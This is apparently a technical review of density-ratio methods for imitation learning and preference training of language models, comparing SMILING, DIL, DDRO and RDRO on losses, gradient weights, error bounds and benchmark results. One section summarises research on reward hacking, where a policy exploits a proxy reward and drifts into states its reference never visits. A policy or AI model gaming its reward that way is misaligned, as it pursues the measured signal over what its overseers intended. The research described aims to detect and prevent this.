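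Wu and colleagues tested SMILING on six simulated tasks, including a humanoid that had to crawl, sit and walk between poles. SMILING learned from five demonstrations without actions and beat all the other methods on five tasks, four of them by a large margin. Their main comparison was with Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the adversarial method of Kostrikov and colleagues. Both used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network size, so the difference is probably due to the reward. On the running task, the adversarial method learned faster at first but began to oscillate after two million steps.

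Scores may work better partly because they are easier to represent. A linear model can learn the scores of the two Gaussians above, which are −x and −4x, but a linear classifier cannot tell the Gaussians apart because they have the same centre. When Wu and colleagues made both methods linear on the running task, the adversarial method's performance dropped much more.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* describes a similar limit for a classifier that uses only the averages, squares and pairwise products of its features. Once these quantities match between expert and learner, the classifier does no better than chance, even if the distributions differ. For example, if the expert passes an obstacle on either side, a learner whose positions follow a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance would often hit the obstacle, but the classifier would output 0.5 everywhere. The estimated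 mixture ratio would then be 1 in every state, and its upper bound would not help detect the mistake.

### States missing from the data

The formula for the ideal classifier applies only where at least one dataset has nonzero density. Elsewhere, the classifier's output depends on how the network extrapolates, so the reward can be arbitrary even when it is bounded.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show how much classifier training can matter near the edge of the data. They study a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalises a policy for moving away from a trusted reference policy. A classifier estimates the ratio of the new policy's density to the reference policy's. This ratio should become enormous where the reference policy never goes. The original code updated the classifier only a few times per round, so its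 estimates were poor and the policy still visited those places. Training the classifier more thoroughly reduced these visits significantly.

Here a large ratio is useful because it steers the policy away, and limiting it too tightly would weaken that effect. In imitation, the same situation corresponds to t close to 0, where the mixture reward is also close to 0. LS-IQ's version gives −1/c there, a clearer but still limited signal to leave.

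Liu, Sun and Zheng also prove that the average error of the estimated ratio shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples. Halving the error would therefore take 16 times as much data. The average is over the reference policy's data, so the theorem gives no guarantee in places that policy never visits. In two of their five environments, the classifier found no such places, and they suspect it may have failed to recognise rare events.

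Collecting more data is the most direct remedy. SMILING keeps the states from all earlier policies, so its estimate of the learner's density does not fall back towards zero when the learner leaves a region. *PDM* adds expert data by training its classifier on fresh states from both an expert policy and its imitator, instead of comparing the imitator with a fixed recording. The classifier's logit, with its sign reversed, also rewards the expert policy for moving closer to the imitator. This method works only when the expert is a program that can keep training. With a fixed set of human demonstrations, the learner can gather more data about its own behaviour, but not about what the expert would have done in states that no demonstration reached.

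## Does the same correction help when language models are trained on human preferences?

After initial training, a language model usually goes through preference training, which makes it more likely to produce the kind of answers that people or another model prefer. This resembles imitation learning, with the preferred answers as demonstrations and the rejected answers in place of the learner's own data. A ratio between the two distributions can have a near-zero denominator here too.

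### Preferred answers as demonstrations

The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The first trains a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The second stage trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training.

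Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, show that both stages can be derived from behavioural cloning. Let p_ref(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and consider a policy proportional to p_ref(y|x) exp r(x,y). Cloning the preferred answers y₊ with this policy means minimising

−r(x,y₊) + log Σ_y p_ref(y|x) exp r(x,y)

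The sum covers every possible answer, so Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model with a distribution that picks the preferred answer y₊ or the rejected answer y₋ with equal probability. Apart from a constant, this leaves −log σ(r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋)), the loss that trains the reward model. The second stage of RLHF then trains the language model to match the cloned policy. The replacement distribution is an equal mixture of preferred and rejected answers, like Liu and colleagues' denominator at α = 0.5.

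The equivalence holds when the penalty strength is 1. At a strength of 0.1, the second stage raises exp r to the tenth power, so the model exaggerates the preferences instead of imitating them.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a method without a reward model, direct imitation learning (DIL). If p₊ is the distribution of preferred answers, the ideal policy is p_ref multiplied by the ratio p₊/p_ref, which is simply p₊. The language model's own ratio to the reference model,

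R(y|x) = p_θ(y|x)/p_ref(y|x)

can therefore serve as the estimate of p₊/p_ref, and fitting the ratio also trains the model. On Llama 3 8B, the default version of DIL scored 49.0% on grade-school maths problems, against 38.7% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that fits the Bradley–Terry model without a separate reward model.

DIL needs samples from the reference model to fit the ratio, but it uses the rejected answers instead, which can make it overshoot. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one short and one long, and the reference model gives each half the time. The short answer makes up 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. With exact averages, DIL's logistic version ends up giving the short answer 89% of the time rather than 80%.

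### A ratio that diverges

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, take the rejected answers into account properly. Their method, DDRO, assumes that the reference model wrote all the answers and that judges preferred the same share α of them for every prompt. The reference model is then a mixture:

p_ref = αp₊ + (1 − α)p₋

where p₋ is the distribution of rejected answers. DDRO estimates the ratio p₋/p₊. Substituting the model p_θ for p₊ in the mixture and rearranging gives the model's version of this ratio:

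g = (1/R − α)/(1 − α)

The logistic loss then averages log(1 + g) over the preferred answers and log(1 + 1/g) over the rejected ones. In the two-answer example, this loss gives the correct 80%.

DDRO is motivated partly by the Bradley–Terry model's inability to represent cycles, where most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. DDRO needs only a label for each answer, not pairs, and Higuchi and Suzuki prove that, under their assumptions, it converges to p₊ as the data grow. However, the two approaches give the same result on their symmetrical example of a cycle if people compare all three pairs equally often. Each answer then wins half the time, so p₊ and p₋ are equal and DDRO leaves the reference model unchanged. Training with a Bradley–Terry model also leaves it unchanged, because all three answers get the same reward.

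The true ratio p₋/p₊ is infinite for any answer that appears only among the rejected ones, and its inverse is infinite for any answer that appears only among the preferred ones. Finite but very large ratios are common with long texts because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. If each of 200 tokens is 1.1 times as likely under one distribution as under the other, the whole answer is about 190 million times as likely. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the steps are independent and identically distributed, the average squared ratio grows exponentially with sequence length.

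Problems arise in training when the model has made a rejected answer more likely. As R approaches 1/α, g approaches zero and log(1 + 1/g) goes to infinity. At that limit, the answer would never be rejected according to the model, yet it was rejected in the data. Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient used to update the model, and suppressed them by passing each answer's loss through the function log σ, which flattens large values.

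This smoothing changes what the model learns. In the two-answer example, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives the short answer every time. Higuchi and Suzuki used the smoothed loss in their main experiments, but the proof of convergence does not cover it.

### Dividing by the mixture

In April 2026, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, replaced DDRO's ratio with the relative density ratio of Yamada and colleagues:

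p₊/[αp₊ + (1 − α)p₋]

This ratio is w_α with preferred answers replacing the expert's states and rejected answers replacing the learner's, so it never exceeds 1/α. The method, RDRO, keeps DDRO's assumption that the mixture equals the reference model, so R is again the model's estimate of the ratio.

Under this assumption, the ceiling is the most that an answer's probability can grow when the rejected answers are discarded. If judges prefer half of the reference model's answers to a prompt, the probability of any remaining answer at most doubles. RDRO is meant to train the model to behave like this filtered reference model.

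With T = log R and φ(T) = log(1 + e^T), the loss is the average of

(1 + α)φ(T) − T

over the preferred answers, plus the average of

(1 − α)φ(T)

over the rejected ones. The gradient raises the probability of each preferred answer with weight 1 − (1 + α)σ(T) and lowers the probability of each rejected answer with weight (1 − α)σ(T). The first weight lies between −α and 1. It reaches zero at R = 1/α and is negative beyond that, so training pulls the model back if it overshoots. The second weight lies between 0 and 1 − α. Takahashi and colleagues note that clipping the gradient is not a substitute, because clipping acts only after a few extreme answers may already have determined the gradient's direction.

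The table gives the weights at α = 0.5. Without smoothing, DDRO's weight on preferred answers is always 1.

| R | DDRO, rejected | Smoothed DDRO, preferred | Smoothed DDRO, rejected | RDRO, preferred | RDRO, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

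RDRO raises the probability of preferred answers most strongly when the model rarely gives them, and this effect fades to zero as they approach the ceiling. Smoothed DDRO does the reverse, so it barely raises the probability of a preferred answer that has become unlikely. In the two-answer example, the model trained with RDRO gives the short answer 80% of the time, which is the correct rate.

However, RDRO's weights are bounded because it fits R directly with a logistic loss, not because of the mixture. DIL's logistic loss is the same as RDRO's at α = 0, and its weights already lie between 0 and 1. DDRO instead subtracts α from 1/R, which can leave a value close to zero. The mixture bounds the target that R is fitted to. At α = 0, this target is p₊/p₋, which can be infinite, but at α = 0.5 it is at most 2.

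This bound on the target holds even if the reference model is not the mixture, and in the experiments it probably isn't. Takahashi and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback answers, which came from a range of other language models, not from the models they were training. If the reference model is not the mixture, RDRO's target is no longer p₊, but RDRO still multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a bounded factor, apart from the rescaling needed to make them sum to one.

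Takahashi and colleagues discuss a different weakness of the assumption, which is that the share of preferred answers varies between prompts. If only 5% of the answers to a hard prompt are good, filtering could make each of them 20 times as likely, but α = 0.5 limits the increase to a factor of 2. They suggest using a small model to estimate α for each prompt.

### Do the error bounds favour RDRO?

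Both papers bound the average squared difference between p_θ and p₊ over the preferred answers. Each bound is a factor multiplied by a bracket containing the lowest loss the model can reach and a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√M, where N and M are the numbers of preferred and rejected answers. The factors are

DDRO: 2(1 − α)²/(α²m₊²μ)

RDRO: 2/(αμ)

Here μ measures how sharply the loss function curves, and m₊ is the smallest probability that p₊ gives to any answer it can produce. For an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, 1/m₊² is about 10⁶⁰, which makes DDRO's guarantee useless for any realistic amount of data. RDRO's factor does not contain m₊ and is only 4/μ at α = 0.5. The bracket also contains a constant that depends on the largest possible ratio. This ratio is 1/α for RDRO but can be infinite for DDRO.

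Removing 1/m₊² improves RDRO's bound, but the bound is probably still uninformative for language models. The proof bounds how quickly the loss changes with the ratio R but measures the model's complexity using its probabilities p_θ. Converting between the two seems to require a factor of 1/p_ref, which is also extremely large for long answers. DDRO's proof appears to have the same gap.

The quantity in the bounds is also a weak measure of success. If two models both give every long answer a probability below 10⁻²⁰, the squared difference between those probabilities is below 10⁻⁴⁰, even if the models behave very differently.

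### Win rates

Takahashi and colleagues compared RDRO with DDRO and KTO, a method based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. All three need only a label for each answer. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3 on two datasets:

- UF-G, drawn from UltraFeedback, has 6,088 preferred and 9,644 rejected answers, with only one kind of answer for each prompt.
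- MIX-14K combines three sources and has 6,750 answers of each kind, with one of each for every prompt.

They set α to the share of preferred answers, 0.39 for UF-G and 0.5 for MIX-14K, and trained each model three times. The score is the percentage of AlpacaEval prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Model and dataset | KTO | DDRO | RDRO |
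|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, UF-G | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3B, UF-G | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3B, UF-G | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Llama 8B, UF-G | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MIX-14K | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3B, MIX-14K | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3B, MIX-14K | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama 8B, MIX-14K | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

On UF-G, RDRO had the highest average for all four models, and its lead was statistically significant for both Llama models. On MIX-14K, RDRO and DDRO were about equal. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that having both kinds of answer for each prompt makes MIX-14K easier, so a better method has less room to show an advantage. On the paired version of MIX-14K, DPO, which also uses the pairing, scored well above RDRO for Qwen 3B (12.4 to 8.8) but slightly below it for Llama 8B (16.0 to 17.1).

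Results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, follow a similar pattern. After training on UF-G, Llama 8B solved 70% with RDRO, 62% with DDRO and 19% with KTO. After training on MIX-14K, it solved 69%, 70% and 67%, respectively. KTO seems to have damaged the model's general abilities on UF-G, so KTO's low win rate there is weak evidence of RDRO's quality.

The ranking of these methods also depends on the training settings. In Higuchi and Suzuki's own experiments on UF-G, which used older models and a different judge, KTO scored higher than DDRO on AlpacaEval for all four models. They trained KTO at ten times the learning rate that Takahashi and colleagues used. RDRO's 1.7-point lead over DDRO on Llama 8B is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but other settings might change it.

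Takahashi and colleagues also varied α. RDRO beat DDRO at every value they tested on UF-G and stayed close to it on MIX-14K. This is reassuring for anyone who cannot estimate the share of preferred answers, but it also suggests that matching the mixture to the true share is not why RDRO works. They did not compare RDRO with DIL's logistic loss, which is RDRO at α = 0. That comparison would have shown what the mixture adds.

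### Is RDRO more stable?

An appendix describes how Llama 8B trained on UF-G. RDRO's gradients were larger than those of KTO and smoothed DDRO, but they did not explode as they can in DDRO without smoothing. Smoothed DDRO moved much further from the reference model on both preferred and rejected answers, which fits its tendency to exaggerate preferences in the two-answer example. RDRO moved less but still widened the gap between preferred and rejected answers. Takahashi and colleagues argue that stability should mean avoiding explosions and excessive drift, not having small gradients. That seems reasonable, although they report these measurements for only one model and one dataset.

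*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on DDRO's instability. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with several methods and averaged its scores on six benchmarks. The model trained with DDRO scored 16.5 and got every maths problem wrong, while the one trained with DIL's logistic version scored 36.4. Qwen 2.5 7B did not collapse when trained with DDRO, and scored 45.3, against 43.7 with DIL. Their formula for DDRO has no smoothing, so they probably tested the version whose weights can diverge.

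They also prevented DDRO's collapse on Mistral without using a mixture ratio, by rescaling the pushes on preferred and rejected answers so that neither overwhelms the other. This raised DDRO's score to 36.3. Together with DIL's result, this suggests that bounded or well-balanced weights are enough to prevent a collapse, even without the mixture's ceiling. They did not test RDRO.

### What carries over to imitation learning

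RDRO uses the same formula as Liu and colleagues' PDEIL, but it trains on fixed data, with no learner gathering new states. Its model never acts on the estimated ratio as a frozen reward, so a misleading reward cannot lead it into states it has rarely visited or make it cycle between policies. Language models also calculate the probability of any answer exactly, while PDEIL has to fit a density to its samples.

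The results therefore suggest that the bounded ratio is easier to estimate, as Yamada and colleagues intended, but they do not test whether it protects a learner that explores. RDRO could still go wrong on answers outside both datasets, because its loss does not measure them directly. The stability plots would not show this, since they track only answers in the data.

Later work has mostly developed other ways to match ratios. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, recast DPO as ratio matching on pairs of answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build on this in *BSO* to train models to be both helpful and safe. Their choice of weight is nearly the opposite of RDRO's. They want the weight to keep growing when a model still favours an unsafe answer over a safe one, and they list the limited weight of the logistic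 loss as a drawback.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) extends the approach to rankings of several answers. One of its two best versions has bounded weights, while the other gives a preferred answer a weight that grows without limit as the model assigns it less probability. Capping the weights is evidently not necessary for good results in their setting.

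In *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the setting closest to PDEIL's. They train language models on multi-step tasks, such as simulated housework. The model first learns from expert demonstrations, then attempts the tasks itself, and its failures become the rejected examples. The denominator therefore comes from the learner's own behaviour, as in PDEIL, but the method does not divide by a mixture. The weight it gives a failed attempt is proportional to a weighted version of R and has no upper limit.
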